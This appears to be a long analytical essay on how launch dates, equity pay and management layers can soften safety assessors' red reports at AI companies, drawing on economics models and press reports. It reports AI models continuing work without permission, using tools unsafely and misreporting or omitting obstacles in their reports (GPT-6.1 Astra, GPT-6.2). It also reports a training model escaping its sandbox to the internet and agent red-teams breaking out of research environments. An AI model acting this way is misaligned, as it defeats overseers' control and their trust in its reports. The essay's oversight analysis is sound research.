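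Test results can also come out after the launch. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in late March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and limitations. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn (2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*) that the card was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published it. At the White House in 2023, the company had promised such reports for all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art.

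The spokesperson said Google had tested the model before release. If so, Google delayed only the paperwork, and we learn nothing from the episode about how its safety staff rated the model. But for at least the first two weeks of public use, outsiders could not check the company's judgement. Google also did not answer when the reporters asked whether the British or American government institutes had examined the model. OpenAI was late that year too, publishing the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the tool's first release.

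OpenAI has since published system cards for its flagship models more promptly. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, the day the company began releasing the model, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also came out on launch day.

David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches before resigning in 2026, thinks the whole company habitually puts off safety work until after launch. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he criticised OpenAI for relying on "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thinks is needed, according to Reuters' *‘Time for trial and error is over’: OpenAI safety employee quits*. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee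 says company’s safety culture is broken* reported that he considered staying to fight for a change of approach but found this almost impossible at the company's pace.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri answered that the company does "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down" (quoted in Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards*). Robinson criticized the company under his own name, unlike the three people who told the Washington Post about the GPT-4o tests, and he had inside knowledge of OpenAI's safety reports. But according to press reports, he objected to the general pace, not to a particular rating being changed to meet a launch date.

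Named testimony from Anthropic is much vaguer. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, wrote when he left in February 2026 that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that he did not say why he was leaving, so his letter is weak evidence about launch dates.

### What an announced date adds

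Before the company announces the 1 March launch date, a delay would lose it a few weeks of sales and perhaps some of its lead over competitors. After the announcement, customers may plan their own work around Larch, and a delay will prompt questions about what went wrong. The launch manager will have to answer those questions, and she will remember who caused the delay.

In the assessor's calculation, announcing a launch date raises *C*, what she personally stands to lose by blocking the launch. Suppose *C* rises from 8 to 10 and the chief executive becomes half as likely to change course, so *d* falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Before the announcement, she would have reported red if she saw more than a 6% chance that someone would later find out she had played down a danger. Now that chance has to exceed 9%.

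Even a launch date known only inside the company can discourage safety staff from reporting red status. OpenAI invited its employees to a launch party for GPT-4o before testing began. One of the Washington Post's sources complained that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The invitation showed every employee what result the leadership expected. Boeing's unit members were under similar pressure to meet aircraft delivery schedules.

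Companies can reduce this effect by announcing a date only after the launch gate. When OpenAI slowed Astra in August 2026, the release date was still unclear to outsiders (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), so OpenAI did not have to break a public commitment.

### The work OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is the best evidence that safety doesn't always give way to the schedule. Right after the Hugging Face break-in in July, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the affected workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

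OpenAI wrote that it announced the slowdown of Astra on 7 August, the day after it reached its conclusion about the Critical rating. The same week, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that OpenAI had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and admitted to "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted that run on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements, but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

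The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model in training exploited a configuration error and reached a public chatbot, even though it was not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for roughly another two and a half hours (Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models. During the pause, it set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI had to fix these flaws before it resumed training, whereas a condition that falls due after launch does not have to be met before the launch goes ahead. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause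 over security concerns*).

Both pauses mainly concerned training, where the danger was that a model would misbehave inside the company. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is a more direct test of whether a red report can stand despite a launch date. OpenAI had planned to release this successor to Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference, it confirmed it had shelved the model.

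Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal why the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (The Free Press Journal) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. In testing, it sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or misreported what it had done. It was also less likely to give up on a hard task. Jain described a trade-off between such gains and safety, and said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

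### Why these decisions went the other way

In 2024, OpenAI's staff expected GPT-4o to pass its tests, and the company's leaders had already chosen the launch date. But by the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on tests that it failed, and senior people were defending delays in public. Jakob Pachocki, the chief scientist, briefed reporters on the August measures, and Sam Altman joined calls for slower AI development a few weeks before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

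OpenAI slowed Astra in August on preliminary results, so clear test failures can't have been necessary for a slowdown. It is harder to separate the effect of the break-in from that of the executives' support. OpenAI told reporters that its August measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But the company's post that day named the break-in as one of two developments that had added urgency to the work. All these decisions came after the break-in, so they can't show what OpenAI would have done with the same test results without it.

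Safety delays are also more likely to become public than softened reports. A company that holds back a model on safety grounds has good reason to say so, particularly when members of Congress are asking questions. If a manager changed a red status to amber to keep a launch date, outsiders would probably learn of it only through a leak or a lawsuit. Three well-publicised stops at one company are therefore weak evidence of how often red reports stay red elsewhere.

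OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but outsiders can't measure the delay because it had announced no date. It began releasing the model 27 days after the August notice and two days after designating it Critical. When it made that designation, its own testers were still carrying out a new round of attacks on the model's safeguards.

GPT-6.1 Astra missed its October launch. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, 17 to 47 days later than an October launch. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that this was days before Anthropic's stock market debut. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the date for that reason.

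GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But they "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI released both models while it was still investigating the cause, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Early tests had also shown that the models were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

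Seven weeks earlier, Jain had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it described its work to users. The fault in GPT-6.2 may be much milder, since leaving out an obstacle is not as bad as misreporting an action. OpenAI also disclosed it. But the company may also have been less willing to accept a second delay than a first. To tell which explanation is right, outsiders would need both versions' scores on the same tests and the pass mark OpenAI set before running them.

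## How does pay reward launching over stopping?

AI companies give their staff much of their pay in company shares, which they hand over gradually. An assessor who loses her job over a red report may therefore also lose shares worth several years' salary. The shares also let her benefit from whatever the company gains by launching.

### How AI companies pay their staff

Salaries are high, but equity can matter more. When Anthropic advertised in May 2024 for an administrator to manage calendars and expense claims, it offered $140,000 to $190,000 a year and called equity "a major component of the total compensation", according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*.

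Equity usually comes as options, which let an employee buy shares later at a price fixed now, or as restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. She earns both by staying at the company, and equity she has earned is called "vested". Many technology companies spread vesting over four years, with the first quarter vesting all at once at the end of the first year. Someone who leaves generally keeps what has vested and loses the rest. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* describes this pattern and adds that OpenAI's hiring materials set out no single standard award.

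Most of Anthropic's restricted stock units also take four years to vest. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) reports that the units could not vest until the registration of the company's stock market listing took effect. Before the listing in November 2026, a red report serious enough to delay it would therefore have delayed the assessor's own shares and those of her colleagues.

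VCCircle reported that, as of 30 September 2026, holders of Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. The unvested $46 billion averages almost $9 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees, but a few people may hold most of it, so a typical employee may have much less.

Employees of a private company can't sell their shares on an exchange, so they usually wait for the company to organise a sale. OpenAI held sales of $1.5 billion in November 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in August 2026, according to Walter's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026). Former employees could take part in the latest one. In 2025 Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell up to a fifth of their shares, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.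 Its April 2026 sale totalled about $4.66 billion, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026).

None of these figures separates safety staff from everyone else. Anthropic's filing does not disclose what individual employees are due, and press accounts of it give details only for top executives. An outsider can't learn from them whether an assessor gets a bonus, what her manager bases it on, or how her equity compares with a launch manager's. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* (2026) reports that the executives' new stock units depend partly on their staying and partly on the listing. It mentions no condition about safety, whereas Boeing has given safety some weight in its bonuses.

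### What a researcher and an executive stand to lose

Suppose the lead assessor on Larch holds $2 million of unvested equity. About 25,000 Anthropic options with the average exercise price of $2.91 would be worth that much at the November offer price of $83 a share.

If her red report delays Larch and the delay lowers the company's value by 1%, she loses $20,000. If the report also raises her chance of dismissal by five percentage points, she loses another 0.05 × $2 million = $100,000 in expectation, because dismissal would forfeit all her unvested equity. In this example, the risk of forfeiture is five times as large a financial deterrent as the fall in the company's value.

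The gap may be wider than this. The share price falls only if her report changes the decision, and if the chance of that is 0.2, as in the earlier calculation, her expected loss from the fall is only $4,000. A fall of 1% is also large for a short delay. At a value of $1.4 trillion, the top of the price range that Anthropic first set for its listing, 1% is $14 billion, more than four-fifths of the third-quarter revenue given in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Investors would probably lower their valuation that much only if they thought the delay had let a competitor get ahead.

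Her next employer might replace some of what she forfeits. If a competitor offered her new equity worth $1.5 million, dismissal would cost her $500,000, and the expected loss would fall to $25,000. But a competitor would grant shares at today's price, which may not make up for options she received when her old company was worth far less. Anthropic's options from 2023 and earlier, for example, had an average exercise price of 52 cents.

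Her expected loss also depends on when she reports. If she is in her eleventh month and nothing vests until the twelfth, she would forfeit all $2 million, but a few weeks later she would keep a quarter of it. Delaying the report until then would save her 0.05 × $500,000 = $25,000 in expectation. If the launch gate falls within those weeks, the company would approve Larch without seeing a red report.

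For an executive with a large vested holding, the share price matters far more than forfeiture. The table uses the example of an executive with 240 million shares and 1.7 million unvested stock units, both valued at $83 a share. Each of the Anthropic co-founders listed in Mint's *IPO* holds roughly that many shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei had that many unvested units at the end of 2025.

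| | Researcher | Executive |
|---|---|---|
| Total equity | $2 million | about $20 billion |
| Unvested part | $2 million | about $140 million |
| Loss if the company's value falls by 1% | $20,000 | about $200 million |
| Expected loss if the chance of dismissal rises by 5 points | $100,000 | about $7 million |

Jared Kaplan, who was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in February, holds 242.4 million shares, so each 1% off the offer price would cost him about $200 million. Money still may not sway him more than it sways a researcher, because someone with $20 billion can lose 1% of it without living any differently, while losing $20,000 might hurt someone with a mortgage. Kaplan is also hard to dismiss because he is a co-founder.

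With the same two percentages, the share price matters more than forfeiture to anyone whose vested equity is worth more than four times their unvested equity. Some long-serving safety staff may be in that position. A Reuters report carried by VCCircle cites an estimate by Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, that 598 Anthropic employees other than the founders would each hold at least $100 million after the listing. Reuters could not verify that number.

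Executives can also negotiate protection against forfeiture. If Anthropic dismisses its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, without cause, he gets a year's salary and some additional vesting, according to Financial Express.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or if they signed it and later broke its terms. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed this in May of that year. Merely acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Piper, as quoted by the blogger Willison, thought the equity was likely to be worth millions of dollars. Business Insider reported that a California employment lawyer had told Vox such a threat was "egregious and unusual".

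Sam Altman apologised within days. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. He had signed one dated April 2023, and Gizmodo, in *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, took the documents as a sign that he did know. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that required a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Kwon acknowledged to employees that the provision dated from 2019 and said his team had noticed it only about a month earlier, according to a Vox extract on the website of a blogger named Hasnain.

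A signature doesn't prove that Altman had read the clause, since chief executives sign many long documents. But some former employees did not believe him. In a court declaration the following year, Todor Markov, who had left OpenAI for its competitor Anthropic, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew and how involved he was (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI withdrew the terms the same month. It told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and release former employees from existing ones.

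The agreements applied to departing staff, and there is no evidence that OpenAI used them against anyone for rating a model red. They would still have made a red report riskier. If the assessor on Larch also had $3 million of vested equity and her company used the same terms, dismissal could cost her $5 million unless she promised silence. If she meant to refuse, a five-point rise in her chance of dismissal would mean an expected loss of $250,000, up from $100,000. The threat could deter her even if the company never carried it out. Because departing staff could not mention the agreement, colleagues who stayed could not tell whether someone's silence meant they had no complaints.

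### Does equity give staff a stake in long-term safety?

Defenders of equity pay argue that it should make employees more careful, because a disaster could ruin the company and people whose shares take years to vest would lose a great deal. This incentive is real, and it can be as strong as the incentive to avoid a delay. If launching Larch now carries a 2% chance of an accident that halves the share price, the expected loss is 1%, the same as the loss from the delay in the example. If the assessor considered only the share price, they would be indifferent between launching and waiting.

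But shareholders do not pay for all the damage from an accident. If Larch did $10 trillion of damage and the company was worth $1 trillion, its shareholders could lose at most $1 trillion. The share price reflects harm to outsiders only to the extent that investors expect lawsuits, lost customers or new laws. An assessor who considered only the value of her shares would therefore give too little weight to the largest disasters.

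Employees can also sell their shares before the harm occurs. At Anthropic, employees who aren't founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and may sell up to another 35% after the results for 2026. If an assessor plans to sell in the spring, a danger that may take three years to appear hardly affects what she gets for her shares. Her unvested equity gives her a longer-term stake in the company, but she keeps it only while she keeps her job, so it may also discourage her from reporting red.

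Investors do not seem to have punished OpenAI for long over the Hugging Face break-in or the pauses in training that followed. In August 2026, the month after the attack, employees sold shares at a valuation of $852 billion, the same as in March, and SmartAsset has since reported that the company was seeking $1.4 trillion. New models came out over the same months, so nobody can isolate the effect of the break-in or the pauses. Still, the episode gives little support to the idea that a falling share price will make a careless AI company more careful, or that stopping work ruins one.

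Some Anthropic employees have pledged equity to charity, and thezvi notes that the company gives employees special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to these pledges. An employee who plans to give her shares away has less to gain personally from a launch, but she may still want them to be worth as much as possible so that the charity gets more.

### Why paying for what is easy to measure can backfire

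A company could avoid some of these problems by rewarding safety staff for good safety work, but much of this work is hard to measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows mathematically why a bonus can be worse than no bonus in such cases.

In one model, a worker divides her time between two tasks. Her employer can measure only one of them, but the work is worthless without the other. She is willing to work a normal week for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how she splits her time, so she follows instructions. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured task, every hour she spends on the other one costs her money. She then moves all her time to the measured task, and the work becomes worthless. The best contract in this model therefore has no bonus.

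Suppose the value of the assessor's work on Larch is the hours she spends running tests times the hours she spends thinking about whether they resemble real attacks. On a fixed wage she spends 20 hours on each, so the value is 20 × 20 = 400. A bonus for each test might get her to work 50 hours, but she would spend all of them running tests, so the value would be 50 × 0 = 0. A tester paid per attempt has the same reason to reword 300 prompts nine times and call the result 3,000 attempts.

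Real assessors are unlikely to react so strongly. Many want to find dangers and would keep thinking about the tests for no extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a bonus does less harm, and can help, if doing more of the measured task makes the other task easier. Running tests might make thinking about them easier by teaching her how Larch behaves. The evidence they cite comes from salespeople and fast-food restaurants, so it supports the general theory but doesn't show how large the effect would be among safety staff.

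Their other recommendation is to put the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. A launch manager could then earn a bonus for shipping, while the assessor earns a fixed wage. Pay rules for control functions in banks follow a similar logic. Two common arrangements can undo this separation at an AI company. If the launch manager has a say in the assessor's performance review, his bonus can affect her pay. And if both hold a lot of equity, both gain when a launch raises the company's value.

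### What bonuses did to bank loan officers

*Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, by Cole, Kanz and Klapper, describes an experiment in India on how pay affects people who assess risks for a living. The researchers asked 206 loan officers from commercial banks to judge real loan applications from small businesses. A bank had already processed the applications, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. In each session, an officer saw files for four loans that had performed, one that had gone bad and one that the bank had declined. The researchers did not tell the officers this mix.

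The researchers randomly assigned the pay scheme for each session. The basic scheme paid 20 rupees for approving a loan that performed, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 rupees for declining. A volume scheme rewarded every approval. A stronger scheme rewarded good loans and penalized bad ones. In some sessions, the officers also had to pay three rupees from an allowance to read each of most sections of a file, which showed how much they would spend on being careful.

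Under the volume scheme, loan officers approved more loans of lower average quality, and profit per loan fell by up to 5% of the median loan size. The stronger scheme made them screen more carefully and raised profit per loan by up to 3.5% of the median loan size, while lending fell only slightly. When the researchers paid the rewards three months late, measures of screening effort fell by 5% to 14%. Equity that vests over four years may therefore be a weak reward for careful work.

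Loan officers on the volume scheme gave applications risk ratings that were up to 0.3 standard deviations too favourable, even though the researchers had told them that the ratings did not affect their pay and that the staff running the experiment would never review them. If ratings follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.3 standard deviations would make an average application look better than about 62% of applications. The officers might have convinced themselves that the loans were safe, or just made their ratings match the approvals they wanted to give, but in either case the ratings were too favourable without anyone editing them.

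The experiment probably exaggerates some effects and misses others. The officers judged old loans in a laboratory, where a bad decision harmed nobody, and they knew the rewards would be modest. They still rejected some loans under the volume scheme, which suggests that reputation or professional habit held them back. More than 90% of defaults occurred within five months, whereas an AI company that wanted to penalise mistaken green ratings might wait years to identify them.

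### What it costs to pay for bad news

A company can reward early warnings instead of penalising mistakes. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, worked out what this would cost when the person who knows about a problem is also doing the work.

In one model, an engineer works on a project, privately learns how likely it is to succeed, and reports this to his employer, who may cancel the project. If cancellation pays him nothing, he will keep quiet as long as the project has any chance of success. To get an honest warning, the employer must pay him more for a cancelled project than for one that fails without warning, but no more than for a success.

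In an example with made-up numbers, if an engineer works carelessly, the project's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so it averages one half. Careful work makes each chance likely in proportion to its size, which raises the average to two thirds, but the engineer would need 10 in extra pay to make up for the effort. If the employer never cancels the project, a bonus of 60 for success is just enough to make him careful, because careful work raises his expected bonus by 60 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 10.

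Suppose the employer now cancels the project whenever its chance of success is below one half. The engineer will admit that the chance is that low only if a warning pays at least half as much as success. But careless work leads to more cancellations, so paying for warnings also rewards carelessness. To keep him careful, the employer has to raise the bonus for success to 120 and pay 60 for a warning. This raises the engineer's average bonus from 40 to 85.

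Cancelling a project is expensive for the employer because nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded, which leaves less evidence of how well the engineer worked. Levitt and Snyder find that honest warnings cost the employer nothing extra if work continues after the warning and the result is unaffected. An amber report is close to this case, since the launch goes ahead and everyone sees the outcome, but a red report that stops the launch does cost the employer extra.

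In the model, the employer does best by promising to let some projects continue even when they are expected to lose money, so that the engineer still has a reason to work hard. That may be sensible when only the employer's money is at risk, but it is much harder to defend when the harm would fall on strangers, whom the model leaves out.

The result applies most directly to the engineers who build Larch and to the launch manager. The assessor did not build Larch, so the company doesn't need to reward her for its success and can pay her the same whichever colour she reports. Levitt and Snyder make this point about independent auditors, who have no incentive to hide bad news until they discover a mistake of their own. An assessor would have that incentive if she passed Larch's safeguards in January and found a flaw in her tests in February. If she holds $2 million of equity in the company, she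 isn't independent in their sense even before she finds a mistake.

The common objection that a bonus for red reports would produce false ones is largely right for assessors. To offset an assessor's expected forfeiture of $100,000, the company would have to pay her about that much for each red report, which would give her a reason to find something wrong with every model. If four of the 20 models she assessed were above the limit, and she reported those four and ten others as red, only 29% of her red reports would be correct, and the people at the launch gate would soon stop taking them seriously.

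The size of the payment for a warning affects when engineers give one. An engineer who is paid 60 for a warning and 120 for a success will warn when the chance of success is below 50%. If the company raised the payment for a warning to 90, he would warn whenever the chance was below 75%, and the company would cancel many projects that would probably have worked.

The company could deal with the assessor's $100,000 more cheaply by letting her keep her unvested equity if it dismisses her. She would gain nothing by choosing red over green, and the company would pay only if it dismissed her. It would presumably want an exception for misconduct, as in Rao's contract, which covers only dismissal without cause. Such an exception could exclude the people who most need the protection. OpenAI says it dismissed its three safety researchers for a breach of trust, so they would have had to disprove that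 to keep their equity.

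## What happens to a red report on its way to the board?

Suppose the lead assessor on Larch reports red despite the personal risk. Several managers, most of whom own shares in the company, will edit her draft before it becomes one paragraph in the board's paper.

### Six ways to soften a report

Each row of the table shows part of the assessor's draft and what the directors might read instead.

| Edit | Assessor's draft | What the directors read |
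|---|---|---|
| Change the rating | "Red: Larch is above the limit for cyber risk." | "Amber: Larch is close to the limit for cyber risk." |
| Narrow the scope | "Larch broke into 4 of 20 practice networks unaided." | "Larch broke into none of the 8 practice networks modelled on hospitals." |
| Average with better results | "Testers got around the cyber safeguards in 3 of 50 attempts (6%)." | "Testers got around Larch's safeguards in 3 of 1,000 attempts (0.3%)." |
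| Put a remedy in place of the finding | "The cyber safeguards do not hold." | "Engineers are strengthening the cyber safeguards." |
| Move the finding to an appendix | First paragraph: "The outside evaluator has not started the required test." | The same sentence, as item 14 of Appendix C |
| Delay the report past the decision | The full report, sent on 24 February | The full report, sent on 2 March, the day after the launch |

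Changing the rating is the crudest edit, because anyone who finds the draft can see the change. The other five edits can leave every sentence true. In the third row, the testers made another 950 attempts to get past safeguards against other dangers, and none succeeded. Pooling all the attempts gives a safeguard failure rate of 0.3%, which would meet the 0.5% limit the company later set, even though the cyber safeguards failed at twelve times that limit.

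Any of these edits can also be made honestly. For example, a paper that leaves out the two practice networks with old software may be more accurate. The simplest check is to ask the assessor whether she would sign the version the board will read.

### Four managers and one red report

A red report can easily lose its red status on the way to the board, even if each manager usually passes it on unchanged. Suppose it goes through four managers, each of whom independently passes it on unchanged with probability 0.8. The chance that it arrives unchanged is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. To raise that chance to 90%, each manager would have to pass it on unchanged about 97.4% of the time.

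Directors who receive an amber report can't be sure that it was amber when safety staff wrote it. If safety staff write 20 red reports and 80 amber ones, and managers soften about 12 of the red ones to amber and leave the rest unchanged, the board will receive about 8 red reports and 92 amber ones. About 13% of those amber reports were originally red.

Real managers don't decide independently, because they work for the same chief executive and hear the same remarks about the launch date. Suppose that half of all launches are relaxed, and in those every manager passes red reports on. In the other half, managers are under pressure and each passes a red report on with probability 0.6. Each manager's average probability is still 0.8, but the chance that a report arrives intact changes.

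| How the four managers behave | Chance that a red report arrives intact |
|---|---|
| Independently, each with probability 0.8 | 41% |
| Half of launches relaxed, half under pressure | 56% |
| All four always make the same choice | 80% |

Correlation between the steps raises the overall chance that a red report reaches the board intact, but the failures cluster in launches under pressure. In those launches, each of the four steps passes the report on intact only 60% of the time, so 0.6⁴ = 13% of red reports arrive intact. A red report filed days before an announced launch date probably belongs in that group. Directors who judged their managers by how reliably they pass on bad news in quiet months would overestimate how much of it reaches the board when a launch is under pressure.

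A second manager can also restore a red rating that the first one removed, but only if he has seen the original draft and knows the rating was red. The 0.8 is made up, and nobody has published a measured value for an AI company.

### Staff who write what their manager expects

A manager doesn't need to edit a report if its author has already written what the manager expects. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that staff can do this even when the manager wants the truth and is only trying to get them to work hard to find it.

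In the basic model, a manager wants an employee to estimate something carefully, such as how dangerous Larch is. He can check her estimate only against his own rougher one, because nobody will ever learn anything more. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains that he then has to reward her according to how close her estimate is to his.

This works well if she knows nothing about his estimate. Both are trying to measure the same danger, so her best guess of his answer is her own honest answer, and careful testing brings their answers closer on average. Problems start when she picks up a hint of what he thinks, perhaps from a remark in a meeting.

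Suppose the company scores danger from 0 to 10, and anything above 7 is red. Her tests point to 8, while his remark suggests he thinks the score is 4. The variance of her error (its average squared size) is 1, and the variance of his is 4. Her uncertainty about what his remark meant adds another 5. Assume the errors are independent and she knows nothing else.

His remark has a variance of 4 + 5 = 9 as evidence about Larch, so it gets a ninth of the weight of her tests. The best estimate of the danger is therefore 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6, which is red. But her pay depends on predicting his estimate. Her tests have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 as evidence about that estimate, and so does his remark, so she should weight them equally and report 6, which is amber.

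Nobody has asked her to lie in this example, and her manager would be glad to hear 7.6. The same incentive would lead staff to report false reds to a manager known to be alarmist. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up this kind of incentive pay to keep its staff honest. He also expected the problem to push firms towards more centralised decisions.

The model fits a red report that stops a launch, because nobody then finds out how dangerous the product would have been. It fits less well if an outside evaluator will test Larch later, since the company could then compare the assessor's estimate with the evaluator's result instead of with her manager's opinion. The model is theoretical, so it can't show how many assessors behave this way.

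Some managers demand the answer they want. Carrier Management (2017) described a study, led by a University of Kansas professor, of middle managers who got their staff to deceive upper management about a unit's performance. Many employees raised ethical concerns, but most went along, some only because they didn't want to lose their jobs. The researchers partly blamed senior managers, who cared so much about the unit's numbers that the middle managers did whatever they could to report the desired ones. The study concerned performance figures, not risk ratings, but a launch date could create the same pressure.

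### Why a company may close the route past the boss

A company could bypass its middle managers by letting assessors write to the chief executive or the board. Many firms discourage staff from going over their manager's head, and *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (Friebel and Raith, 2004) offers a reason unrelated to hiding bad news.

In their model, a manager recruits a subordinate. If she can talk directly to the people at the top, they may discover that she is better than he is and give her his job. A manager who fears this will hire someone weaker. If all communication has to go through him, he can safely hire the best person he finds, but the people at the top lose useful information.

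Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on whose losses count. Suppose a strong assessor is worth 10 a year more to the company than a weak one. Suppose also that a direct channel to the board would bring one extra warning every twenty years, which would save the company 100. The channel is worth 5 a year to the company, less than the 10 from the stronger assessor, so the company does better to close it. But if the same warning would also save strangers 1,000, the channel is worth 55 a year in total.

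The model also concerns information about who is good at the job. A channel that carried only risk ratings would threaten the head of safety less, although he would still look bad if the board received a red rating for a risk he had marked amber.

### What OpenAI's directors were in a position to know

Official inquiries have found softened papers at banks, but no inquiry into AI companies has been as thorough. The best public evidence about AI companies comes from the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where former employees and directors testified under oath. Musk claimed that the company had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders.

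In the most concrete episode, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She said the model did not pose a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). Her admission about the risk makes her more credible. She also conceded that, in her speculative opinion, OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company. TechCrunch described the India release as one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to briefly fire Sam Altman in November 2023.

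Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Her testimony is strong because she took part in the conversation, but she now runs a competing AI company. She also said that Altman would tell one person one thing and "completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

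Tasha McCauley, who voted to fire Altman and resigned from the board after he returned, testified more broadly that the board's concerns included lies and resistance to oversight. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). If directors can't rely on the chief executive, he becomes a fifth person who might soften a report. In the earlier calculation, adding a fifth person who passes the report on intact with probability 0.8 cuts the chance that it reaches the board intact from 41% to 33%. But McCauley did not identify a particular safety report that Altman had altered in that account.

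The weakest item is a claim by Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo asked David Schizer, a paid expert on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer is about what boards should tolerate and is not evidence that the conduct happened.

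Altman rejected Musk's central claim when he testified, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury rejected the lawsuit that month, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The verdict doesn't establish whether Murati or McCauley was right about Altman, because Musk could have lost even if both were.

None of these accounts describes anyone rewriting a red report. In India, users had the model before the safety board evaluated it. In the episode Murati described, the alleged false clearance was a reason not to ask for a review. Helen Toner, another director at the time, gave an example of news that nobody sent to the board when she said on a 2024 podcast that it had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

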